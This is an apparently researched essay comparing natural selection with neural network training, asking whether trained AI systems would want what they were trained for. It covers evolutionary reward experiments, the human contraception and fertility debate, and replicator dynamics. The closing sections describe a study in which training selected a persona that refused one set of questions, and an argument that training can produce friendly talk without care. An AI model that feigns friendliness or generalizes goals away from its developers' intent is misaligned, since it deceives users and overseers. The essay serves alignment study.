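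The agent in the model always wants reproductive success, so the model explains why selection would add wants for food and sex to that want, but not why a squirrel has no want for descendants at all. The reason is probably that a squirrel has no idea how its actions affect the number of its descendants. Wanting them wouldn't change anything it did, and the brain needed to represent the want would use energy.

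### Optimal rewards

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent makes a single decision, but animals also learn over a lifetime, and what they want affects what they learn. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) studies this effect using reinforcement learning. It treats reward as a signal produced inside the animal, which the animal learns to obtain, and asks which inherited reward would best serve the animal's fitness.

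The following year, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the answer as a formula:

*r*\* = arg max over *r* in *R* of E<sub>*E* ~ *P*</sub> E<sub>*h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *E*⟩</sub> [*F*(*h*)]

Here *A* is a particular learner and *R* is the set of reward functions it could have. To test a reward function *r*, we draw an environment *E* from the distribution *P* and let the learner live in it while learning from *r*. This produces a life history *h*, whose fitness is *F*(*h*). The optimal reward function, *r*\*, gives the highest average fitness over many environments and lives.

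The set *R* includes a reward equal to fitness, so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well as that one. The formula doesn't determine whether another reward does better, or by how much. The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds where fitness was the amount of food eaten or the time spent not hungry.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions in one grid world, with food in one corner and water in another, each over lives of 75,000 steps. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature couldn't eat. Many reward functions beat the best one that depended only on hunger, and all of those penalised thirst. But the penalty had to be about the right size, because creatures that disliked thirst too much spent their time drinking and ate too little.

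In another experiment, two boxes each held food while closed, and the food escaped soon after a creature opened the box. In one version, there was no food for the first half of a creature's life. The best reward function gave some reward for opening boxes, so the creatures learned where the boxes were and how to open them before any food appeared. Once it did, they ran back and forth between the two boxes. Creatures rewarded only for eating mostly waited near one box for it to close.

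The largest difference came from a world with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them, and after the creature ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The creature couldn't see a worm until it reached it, and its planning took no account of which corridors it had just checked. Singh and colleagues compared three creatures over lives of 10,000 steps:

| What the creature was rewarded for | Average number of worms eaten |
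|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and especially doing things it had not done recently in the same place | 408.7 |

The creature that wanted only to eat did worse than one that wanted nothing. It got stuck because it kept expecting food where it had found some before. A strong reward for novelty made it search the corridors systematically.

This result arose largely because of the creature's poor memory. If it had remembered which corridors it had checked, it could presumably have found worms efficiently without any liking for novelty. Singh and colleagues say that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for a learner's limitations. They also say that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner with a suitable learning method, an adequate picture of its surroundings, an unchanging environment and enough time.

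The same idea could explain curiosity. Psychologists once tried to explain all motivation by bodily needs such as hunger, but hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats would cross electrified grids to reach one. Babies explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues infer that selection directly built a want to explore because exploring tended to bring benefits later. If so, curiosity is as much an evolved want as hunger, even when a particular bout of exploring achieves nothing.

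Their account also separates what an animal should inherit from what it should learn. The boxes' locations varied between worlds, so an inherited want for the north-east corner would have been useless. But food was always in boxes, so an inherited liking for opening them was useful.

In these experiments, the researchers searched through lists of reward functions. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, instead let reward functions evolve through simulated births and deaths. Their creatures inherited their parents' reward functions with random changes, learned from those rewards, and had more children if they kept their energy up. The creatures evolved positive rewards for food.

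### Creatures that inherited their own standards

The idea of evolving an inner standard of good and bad goes back at least to *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992). *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the experiment. Simulated creatures moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. Each creature had two small neural networks. The first gave a score for how good the creature's situation was, and it was inherited and stayed the same for life. The second controlled the creature's movements and changed as it learned.

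At every step, if the first network rated the creature's new situation higher than the previous one, the creature became more likely to repeat the action that had led to it. Ackley and Littman didn't program in any measure of fitness. Creatures that found enough food could reproduce, with mutations, and those that starved or met a predator died. If a mutated network rated being near a predator as good, the creature would learn to approach predators and would probably not live long.

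Populations that both evolved and learned survived longest on average. Those that only learned did almost as well, and those that only evolved did much worse. In the successful runs, the genes that made creatures rate food as good stayed nearly constant at first, because the young needed that rating to learn to approach food. Later, those genes began to vary, and the genes for initial movements became constant instead. Creatures were now born approaching food, so it mattered less whether they also rated it as good. An inherited want can therefore fade once creatures inherit the behavior they once had to learn.

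The original chapter left out many settings and reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of creature, for up to 2,000 steps each. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone 1,015, and those with evolution alone 837, slightly worse than creatures moving at random (864). The order matches the original, but populations with both lasted only about 6 per cent longer than those with learning alone. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules made a bigger difference, raising average survival with both evolution and learning to 1,277 steps.

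These experiments show that selection can produce inner standards without anyone specifying them. They are weaker evidence that evolved standards are much better than arbitrary ones, because the creatures that learned without evolving did almost as well. Evolution may need more than 2,000 steps to produce a larger advantage, though the original experiment also found only a small one.

### Getting better at pursuing the wrong target

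An inherited standard can also be wrong, and a better learner won't necessarily notice. Lo and Zhao prove a result about this in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026). In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and the environment, which is the same for everyone, determines which action succeeds in that generation. Over many generations, a family line grows fastest if the proportion of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. A line that always made the same choice would die out the first time the other action succeeded.

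Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment changes, raising the best proportion for one action from 40 to 60 per cent. If only natural selection operates and one individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour, the population takes about 145 generations to recover 99 per cent of the lost growth. They compare this with "agent-directed evolution", which is meant to represent AI systems that improve themselves. Here individuals also generate variants of their own behaviour, keep the one an evaluator prefers, learn further, and pass on the result. The same recovery then takes about six generations, even with one variant at a time.

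The evaluator may, however, favour the wrong proportion. If the best proportion is *p* and the evaluator's target is *t*, behaviour moves towards *t* just as quickly as it would have moved towards *p*. The line then keeps losing growth in every generation, by the amount

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*))

More variants only bring behaviour to the wrong target sooner. The population can still recover, because individuals that already behave correctly leave more descendants and gradually take over. In the long run, the population's loss shrinks at a rate of 2*D* per generation, which is very slow when the error is small. For example, if the right proportion is 60 per cent and the target is 55 per cent, the loss halves only about every 68 generations. With Lo and Zhao's other settings, the gap between behaviour and the wrong target would halve about every 1.7 generations.

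A want for sweetness resembles this evaluator. An animal can learn to get better at finding sweet things without learning whether they are still good for it. Only selection on survival and reproduction corrects the want, and it does so slowly when the want is only slightly wrong. The model starts with a wrong target, so it doesn't explain how a learner would come to have one. The recovery also requires some individuals to have the right behaviour from the start, because the model has no mutation to introduce it later.

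### When selection would favour a want for the criterion itself

A want for fitness itself becomes more useful as an animal's causal knowledge improves. In the sweet-food example, the animal had to judge food more accurately than it could by sweetness, and the same requirement applies to real animals judging mates, shelter and danger. General intelligence might not be enough, since a clever animal can still be wrong about which foods cause healthy births. It would need to know how its choices affect fitness, or at least how unreliable its own judgments are.

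Fast feedback would help an animal learn which behaviours lead to reproductive success. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an argument by the economist Arthur Robson that an agent rewarded only for descendants has too small a sample to learn from. Suppose that one food raises a litter's chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent. An animal would have to compare nearly 400 litters on each diet to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is more than a squirrel could raise in its lifetime. Taste provides feedback almost immediately, as it did for the hummingbirds that gave up on plain water after a quarter of a second. Learning from reproductive success is especially slow because many other choices made before the result might have caused it. A coding agent in training, by contrast, may be scored within minutes.

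Fixed wants are less useful when environments vary. Suppose sweet food helps an animal 90 per cent of the time in some places and 30 per cent in others, and the animal is equally likely to be born in either. If a right choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, a fixed want for sweet food averages 0.2, while judgement that is right 70 per cent of the time averages 0.4. In this example, judgement does better when more than a third of the places are the unfavourable kind.

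However, the variation has to be something an individual can learn about. In Pontes's study of evolving digital organisms, environments that stayed stable across generations favoured reflexes. Learning evolved when conditions differed between generations but stayed consistent for periods within a lifetime. An inner value system evolved alongside the behaviour and supported the learning.

Even when environments vary, selection can favour a simpler goal than fitness. When the boxes moved from world to world, the best inherited reward was for opening boxes, because that still led to food in every world. If food had sometimes been in boxes and sometimes on trees, a general want for food and some curiosity might have been enough. Selection would favour a want for fitness itself only if the environments differed so much that no simpler goal worked well in most of them, and the animal could work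 out what would raise its fitness in each.

To build a want for reproductive success, selection would need a series of small changes, each of which helps. Liking steak a little more can help an animal that understands nothing about nutrition, but a faint want for descendants doesn't help an animal that doesn't know where descendants come from. Selection therefore won't strengthen that want until the animal has much of this knowledge. By then, the animal already has strong wants for food and sex, which usually lead to descendants, and a new want would have to improve on them.

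## Do humans want what evolution selected them for?

Humans understand how reproduction works, and in the last century or so many have also learned about genes. If any animal could make use of a desire for reproductive success, humans could. Writers on AI cite the human case more than any other, usually to argue that a process can select for one thing over millions of years and still produce minds that want other things. Critics of this argument consider humans an example of selection succeeding.

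### Contraception and gamete banks

Much of the argument relies on the example of contraception. In an early essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky notes that human brains make sex enjoyable whether or not it could produce a child. He asks why evolution, which selects genes purely by how many copies they leave, produced brains that invented condoms. The likely reason is that our ancestors knew too little to benefit from wanting descendants.

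In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...* (2025), another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of sperm and egg banks, which gave ordinary people a chance to have hundreds of offspring. People "mostly reacted with a yawn". They queue round the block for a new video game, but not to donate sperm or eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that plenty of people want a couple of children and that some want many, but say that most have no drive to have as many as possible. They use this to support the claim that an AI trained to paint a barn red might do so for many reasons besides caring about red barns.

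The lack of queues to donate sperm and eggs is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky and Soares give no figures for donors, egg donation involves hormone injections and a surgical procedure, and sperm banks reject many applicants. Still, these obstacles would hardly put off someone who mainly wanted to spread his genes. Banks often pay sperm donors, whereas a commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay on the other side of the dispute, pointed out that men could be paying their life savings to donate.

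### The chromosome poll

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an informal online poll, answered largely by Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, in which a "shady superbeing" offers a deal. If you pay $1, a million children born around the world next year will each carry one of your chromosomes, picked at random. Their parents have agreed, and the children will never know you. More than 1,500 people answered, and 51.1 per cent accepted. When the price rose to $10,000, about 30 per cent did. In a similar poll that offered a thousand children whom the respondent would never know, 57 per cent said yes.

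The offer is better than Yudkowsky and Soares realised. They divide a million by 46, the number of chromosomes in most human cells, and conclude that accepting is equivalent to having about 21,739 children. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right sum is

1,000,000 ÷ 23 ≈ 43,500 children

Their figure is wrong because it treats every child as a clone of the parent. With the corrected figure, a person who pays $10,000 gets the genetic equivalent of one child for about every 23 cents, and about 70 per cent of respondents still declined.

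Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the polls too seriously. Some people may have refused the offer because they distrusted the superbeing making it. Others may have accepted out of altruism, thinking that their genes would make the next generation slightly healthier. Yudkowsky's followers also aren't a representative sample of humanity. And a person might want more descendants but still think it wrong to fill the world with their own chromosomes. The polls therefore can't show that people have no desire for copies of their genes. They do suggest that in many people any such desire is weak enough for suspicion, a moral objection or a moderate price to outweigh it.

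### Counting people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell thinks evolutionary success should be judged by something like the number of copies of human genes, not by whether people use condoms. He considers the human brain a great success by that measure. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. Cannell was answering Soares, who had predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI, in which a system's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up, and had cited human evolution as a precedent.

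Cannell thinks a real failure would have been a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that happened often, we might have found the ruins of dinosaur cities, and we haven't. He thinks it doesn't matter that many individuals use contraception or have no children, because most individuals in most species fail to reproduce anyway. He adds that some people do consciously want descendants, such as the old nobility with its talk of bloodlines and legacies, and that their genes would become more common if other motives for having children began to fail.

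Several commenters objected to the measure because, they said, natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to rival genes, not genes that make a species numerous. A commenter called TekhneMakre showed how the two can conflict with the example of a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Suppose, for illustration, that carriers always have 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and that everyone's offspring fall by half once the whole species carries the gene. The gene still spreads to everyone, because carriers have more offspring than non-carriers at every stage. The species ends up with 1.1 × 0.5 = 55 per cent of the offspring it had before. A gene with the reverse effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

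Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups and produces defences against genes that harm those groups. He also said that humans have succeeded on any reasonable definition of fitness. His critics replied that the vast majority of selection happens between genes within a population. One added that no search could fail if we looked at its most extreme result and then called that its target.

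The critics have the stronger argument on the biology. How much of a species there is also depends heavily on what one counts. The blogger tailcalled points out in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. A commenter who sided with Cannell proposed measuring total body mass, but conceded that cattle then beat humans because people breed them for food. Cattle show why a species' success is weak evidence of what its members want. There are so many of them because people like beef and milk, and nobody would infer that cows have an unusually strong desire for descendants. Much of the growth in human numbers likewise came from farming and medicine, which kept more children alive.

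Cannell's count supports a modest version of the fit claim. Human drives evolved among small groups of foragers, yet they led the population to keep growing as people moved into villages and then cities. Anyone who says that intelligence must quickly ruin the fit between drives and reproduction has to explain this growth. But humans are a single case, and the absence of dinosaur cities adds little evidence, because human-like intelligence may be very rare.

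### Is fitness a target at all?

Kaj Sotala objects to the usual argument's starting premise, that evolution optimised humans for fitness. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), he argues that evolution selects for particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so.

His main example is the peppered moth. Most of these moths in England were light until factory soot blackened some cities. Dark moths were harder for birds to see there, so they became common. When the air cleared, light moths became common again. Biologists can say that selection raised fitness throughout, but it favoured different colours at different times.

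Sotala then imagines breeding moths for lightness. He starts with 100 moths, in which a "light" version of a gene has 120 copies and a "dark" version has 80. He lets all the light moths breed, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the next generation has 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. Fitness here is the number of new copies per old copy:

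- light version: 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45
- dark version: 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5

Sotala says it would be odd to describe this breeder as optimising for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the fitness numbers measure how strongly his choices favour them. The equations stay the same if birds choose the moths instead. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper comparing four definitions of fitness, similarly argues that each of them can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

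Selection can even reverse itself without any outside change. Sotala cites a textbook's example in which some bacteria evolve a toxin and an antidote to it. While these bacteria are rare, killing competitors is worth the energy it takes to make the toxin. Once they have taken over, every survivor is immune, so making the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which leaves the population vulnerable again to any bacterium that makes both.

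Sotala argues that if evolution selected for a changing collection of traits, we should compare people's wants with those traits instead of with fitness. Selection favoured people who cared for their children and who were jealous in some circumstances, and people still have both traits. He sees this as weak evidence that an AI system would continue to want what its developers selected for, especially since developers can keep their criterion constant.

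A commenter posting as leogao accepted most of this biology but not the conclusion. He argued that the breeder, unlike the birds, chooses a colour first and then arranges who reproduces. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive and reproduce, and the favoured colour follows from that. If moths become darker or lighter depending on which helps them survive, survival and reproduction describe what selection favours better than any colour does.

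Leogao also argued that targets shift in reinforcement learning as well as in evolution. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself, might benefit from a tactic that beats weak opponents until its opponents learn to defend against it. The tactic then stops earning reward. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was still rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria faced selection for opposite traits, as if someone had begun to reward AlphaGo for losing.

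This reply seems mistaken, because making a toxin is the bacterium's tactic, and reproducing corresponds to winning the game. Selection favoured the bacteria that left more copies at every stage of the cycle, just as training favoured the versions of AlphaGo that won. Sotala makes a better point, which is that a Go program can represent a winning board from the start of its training, while no bacterium, and until recently no human, could represent genetic fitness. That difference might make an AI system more likely than an animal to aim at what it was selected for.

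His argument does help with the fit claim, because to judge that claim we need to ask which drives selection favoured in the past and whether people still have them. leogao also thinks that humans mostly keep the drives that evolution gave them, but he says the number of children those drives lead to has changed.

### Did contraception break the link?

Sotala doubts that even this changed as suddenly as people suppose. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a baby dies unless someone feeds and protects it for years. Selection therefore also gave people a desire to have children and look after them. And people limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide.

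Sotala quotes figures from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of research on how different societies raise children. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, so they tend to want few. Farmers can put children to work early, so they have more. Sotala infers that people inherited a way of weighing children against other things, which leads to small families in some conditions and large ones in others. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people live more like foragers again. If so, small families today might be a normal result of the inherited drives.

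Another commenter noticed a weakness in the account. Infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous pregnancy that uses a great deal of energy. A woman who can prevent the pregnancy is in a new situation. Sotala agreed that the two are not equivalent. The reason people limit their families also matters. A forager who can't carry two infants may raise more surviving children by having fewer births, so her restraint may serve her fitness. That is harder to argue for a well-off couple who stop at one child because they like to travel.

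Sotala argues that people still want children, citing a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78 per cent include people who had children without particularly wanting them, so the share who want children may be lower. Even so, many people plan to have children although they can now easily avoid it, which would be hard to explain unless many wanted children for their own sake.

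### Birth rates in 2026

Women worldwide had an average of five children in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The United Nations put the figure at 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 in its 2024 estimates. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports an analysis by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think that in 2026 the world has probably dropped below the rate that keeps a population stable. They put that rate at about 2.2, allowing for child deaths in poorer countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

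Fertility in many countries is far below replacement. The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026) gives 1.34 births per woman for the European Union in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001. To Vima (2026) reports a calculation that puts the American rate at 1.57 in 2025. Aris gives 0.87 for Singapore. Africa, at 4.0, is the only region still above replacement, according to the Pew Research Center.

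These numbers weaken Cannell's argument more than they support Yudkowsky and Soares's. Cannell counts people, so his measure will begin to fall if the population does, although a species of several billion is nowhere near extinction. If fitness is defined by relative frequency, a low national birth rate doesn't by itself show that anyone is failing, because a couple with two children in a country where the average is 1.3 is increasing the relative frequency of its genes. The evidence that people don't maximise fitness comes from comparing the number of children they have with the number they could have had.

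Birth rates are also a poor guide to what people want, since people may have fewer children than they would like. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, education and the move to cities, and concluded that none of them explains the pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If so, people could want children as much as ever but more often put other wants first.

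### Could selection now favour wanting children?

Before people could reliably prevent pregnancy, the desire for sex led to children whether or not couples wanted them. With contraception, the number of children people have depends more on their desire for children, so selection might now strengthen that desire. Cannell relies on this selection as a safeguard, and some of his critics also expect it to happen eventually.

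A simple calculation shows how fast this could happen in the most favourable case. Suppose that a tenth of a population strongly wants children and averages three per woman, while everyone else averages 1.5. Suppose also that people have children only within their own group, and that every child grows up to belong to that group. After three generations, the group that strongly wants children has grown from 10 per cent of the population to about 47 per cent, and average fertility has risen from 1.65 children per woman to about 2.2.

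In real families, children of parents who wanted many children often want few themselves, and the resemblance that does exist may come from upbringing or religion instead of genes. In the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment*, one commenter expected groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace groups with few. Another answered that the differences between such groups are mainly cultural, so outside influence can erode them. Culture can keep birth rates high for a long time, but selection can make the wish for a large family part of human nature only if that wish is partly genetic.

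Birth rates have not rebounded so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated a common worldwide trend from the individual trends of 236 countries, and found that 219 of the individual trends pointed downwards and none had levelled off. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) projects that 44 populations with fewer than 1.5 births per woman in 2023 will all still be below that level in 2038, despite a modest average rise. The United Nations projects the same for only 35 of them. Such forecasts have limits, and Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* notes that many models assume a rebound because rates have rebounded before. Even without a rebound, selection could already be favouring people who want children. Reliable contraception has been common for only a few generations, so the effect may still be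 too small to see amid much faster cultural change.

Selection would also favour other traits that led to more births. One commenter gave the example of a tendency to forget to use condoms. The birth rate could recover this way without anyone wanting children more than before.

### Wanting children and wanting copies

Even if selection produced people who badly wanted large families, they might still not want fitness. Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that caring about one's children is different from caring about their genomes. He asks whether you would feel that almost everything of value was gone if your children could move their minds into silicon and leave their DNA behind. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A creature that wanted only fitness would eagerly accept, but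 most people would find the offer abhorrent.

Cannell thinks that such tests demand too much. Biologists introduced the concept of inclusive fitness only in 1964, so no ancient Sumerian could have wanted it by name. But Cannell says that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted it in any sense that a human brain could manage. He has a point about names, since a person can want fitness without having heard of genes, just as people wanted water before anyone knew about hydrogen.

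The silicon example is also less decisive than Soares suggests. One of Cannell's commenters observed that evolution's whole history is equally consistent with selection for copies in DNA and selection for copies in any format that works like DNA. That history therefore can't settle whether a parent of silicon children would be failing to pursue what evolution selected for. Adoption avoids this ambiguity. Many parents love an adopted child as they would a biological one, though the child usually carries no more of their genes than a stranger does. They want a child to raise and love, and through most of history this desire usually spread the parents' genes.

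The aim claim is therefore false for nearly everyone if it means that people's drives are directed at genetic contribution. A looser version, that people want something close to genetic contribution, is true of many parents and probably of Cannell's Sumerian. The fit claim is more plausible, since love of children, like the taste for sex, would have helped foragers pass on their genes. Sperm banks don't count against it. When a commenter challenged Sotala to explain why men ignore them, he replied that there were none in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured using them. This is a good defence of the fit claim, but it implies that people have no general drive to spread their genes by whatever means are available.

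Sotala later distinguished two conclusions that people draw from this. He accepts the weaker one, that a drive keeps operating when its consequences change, so a system trained towards a goal in one context may not serve that goal in another. He rejects the stronger one, that human history shows the resulting behaviour will depart unrecognisably from the goal. Soares also distinguishes the two claims but defends a version of the stronger one. He thinks small differences between two aims grow as a mind gains power to pursue them, because the best way to achieve one aim is seldom the best way to achieve the other.

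Human reproduction gives him some support. Three centuries ago, a farmer who wanted a family might have had six children, and one who wanted as many descendants as possible might have had a dozen. Today, with the same desires, the first could have two children and the second several hundred.

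## Does training shape a neural network the way natural selection shapes a brain?

Evidence from squirrels, beetles and people applies to AI systems only if training works enough like natural selection. In one very simple case, the two processes follow the same equation. Real training differs from both that case and evolution in ways that matter for only some claims about drives.

### The shared equation

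Imagine a system that faces the same situation again and again and picks one of a few actions each time. Its *policy* gives each action *a* a probability *p*(*a*). If *u*(*a*) is the action's payoff, the system's average payoff is

*ū* = Σ *p*(*a*) *u*(*a*)

Training usually doesn't set the probabilities directly. It adjusts a score *θ*(*a*) for each action, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

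*p*(*a*) = e<sup>*θ*(*a*)</sup> / Σ e<sup>*θ*(*b*)</sup>

A policy gradient method shifts the scores in the direction that raises the average payoff fastest. That direction depends on how one measures the size of a shift. The *natural* policy gradient measures it by how much the policy itself changes, which makes each score rise at the rate *u*(*a*) − *ū*, the action's payoff minus the average.

Under softmax, an action's probability changes at a rate of *p*(*a*) times the difference between the rise in its own score and the average rise in all the scores. Since *u*(*a*) − *ū* averages out to zero, only the action's own term remains:

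d*p*(*a*)/d*t* = *p*(*a*) [*u*(*a*) − *ū*]

Evolutionary theorists know this as the replicator equation. In their version, *p*(*a*) is the share of a population that has inherited behaviour *a*, and *u*(*a*) is the fitness of those who have it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this match between one learner's probabilities and a population's shares the "population-policy equivalence". In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) built a learning algorithm for neural networks on the equation and proved that the algorithm amounts to using the natural gradient for the softmax step.

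Suppose a system can take three actions, with payoffs of 1, 2 and 10. It currently takes the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and never takes the third. Its average payoff is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

| Action | Probability | Payoff | Payoff minus average | Rate of change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.24 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | +0.6 | +0.24 |
| C | 0 | 10 | +8.6 | 0 |

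The system moves from A towards B. C is by far the best action, but it never gets stronger because the system never tries it. A population is in the same position when no mutation has produced the best variant. Both processes strengthen whatever does better than average among the behaviours that actually occur.

The equation includes payoffs but not motives. It gives some support to the fit claim, because behaviour with higher payoffs in training grows at the expense of behaviour with lower ones. It provides no evidence for or against the aim claim, because two motives that lead to the same actions throughout training earn the same payoff, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

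### Where the equation stops applying

A softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so the example above is a limiting case. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the natural gradient in separate steps, each of which multiplies an action's probability by an exponential of its estimated worth and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Even an action with a one-in-a-million chance could soon become the most likely under that rule if the algorithm were given its payoff. But a real system learns an action's payoff by trying it, and in 100,000 attempts there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never tries a one-in-a-million action.

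*Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised form of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, follows the replicator equation when its steps become infinitely small. The match is exact only if the algorithm uses the true value of every action, which practical algorithms have to estimate.

A more important limit is that the *ordinary* policy gradient, which measures a shift by how far the scores move, follows a different equation. It changes each score at the rate *p*(*a*)[*u*(*a*) − *ū*], which includes the action's probability as an extra factor. In the example, A and B change by −0.1152 and +0.1152, about half as fast as before. The gap is much larger for rare actions. If C starts with a probability of 0.001, taken from B's share, the ordinary gradient strengthens it about 140 times more slowly than the natural gradient.

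This makes a system slow to change an established habit. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a game in which a player wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, a learner using the ordinary gradient rarely plays tails, so it gets little push towards tails when tails begins to win. When the researchers added a third option that always loses, the learner's shortfall compared with playing tails throughout grew in proportion to the length of the game. For a learner that followed the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed nearly constant as the game got longer.

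The ordinary gradient also favours some motives over equally successful ones. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with several fixed policies, where training changes only how often each one takes control. They prove that policies with less than the highest reward fade away, and that if two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that started out more common becomes more common relative to the other.

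Their equations show how large this effect can be. Suppose that two motives both earn full reward and start with 30 and 20 per cent of the control, while a useless one has the other 50 per cent. The shares by the time the useless one has shrunk to 1 per cent are:

| | Start | Natural gradient (replicator) | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive X (full reward) | 30% | 59% | 82% |
| Motive Y (full reward) | 20% | 40% | 17% |
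| Useless motive | 50% | 1% | 1% |

Under the ordinary gradient, motive Y's share shrinks during training, even though no other motive earned more reward. In this toy model, a motive's share grows only if it both succeeds in training and is already common when reinforcement learning begins. In a language model, how common it is at that point depends largely on pretraining.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea on small language models. They first trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. The same questions appeared under two labels. Alice answered correctly under "Distribution: A" and refused under "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. The model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. After that,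 the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B.

The model could still answer the second set, since the questions were identical. Training had selected one of two policies the model already had, much as natural selection favours one of two variants in a population, and the refusals were part of the selected policy. But Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the two characters into the model, and an ordinary model's dispositions may not be so clearly separated. In an ordinary network, the same parameters affect behaviour in many situations, so rewarding one action can strengthen another that the network has never tried. The replicator equation does not capture this effect. It also does not describe pretraining, in which the network learns to match text rather than which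 of its actions are rewarded.

### A small genome and a learning brain

Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain with innate rewards and a way of learning. The brain then learns over a lifetime. Training a neural network skips these stages, because gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce the network's behaviour. The AI researcher Quintin Pope emphasizes this difference in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), where he argues that evolution could influence people's values only indirectly, because the genome has no direct access to what a brain learns.

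Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, but the animal passes on only its genes. Humans partly avoided this loss by passing on knowledge through culture, which in Pope's view explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. A network in training keeps what it learned from one update to the next, so he sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump. His argument is about a system's abilities and doesn't address what the system would use them for.

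In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same difference and reach a gloomier conclusion. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's small size helped make people kind. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A few genes couldn't hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so selection produced the simpler design, people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without any care behind it.

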